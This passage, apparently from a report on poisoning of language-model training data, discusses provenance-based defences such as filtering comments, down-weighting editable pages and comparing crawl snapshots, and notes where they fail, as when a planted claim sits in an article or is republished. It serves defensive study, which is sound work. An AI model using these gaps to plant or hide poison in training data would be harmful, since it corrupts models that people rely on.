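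### Checking where text came from

For a common subject, a useful defence has to remove more poison than clean text, and the origin of a text may be a better sign of poison than its wording. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers filter comments separately from the main text of a page, or leave them out. Developers could also give less weight to pages that anyone can add to, and compare copies of a page from different dates to find text users added later.

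These measures would lower *f* and leave articles and encyclopedia entries mostly intact, but they would also remove useful discussions. Graf and colleagues didn't test how much poison these measures would stop. Some of the necessary information is already available, since the developers of xGen-small record each document's address, its crawl date and how many different sites carried it.

Separating comments from articles doesn't help when the planted claim is in the article itself. Blocking known sources also has limits. Once other sites have republished an article, as with the Chinese state media text, its address may reveal little about who wrote it.
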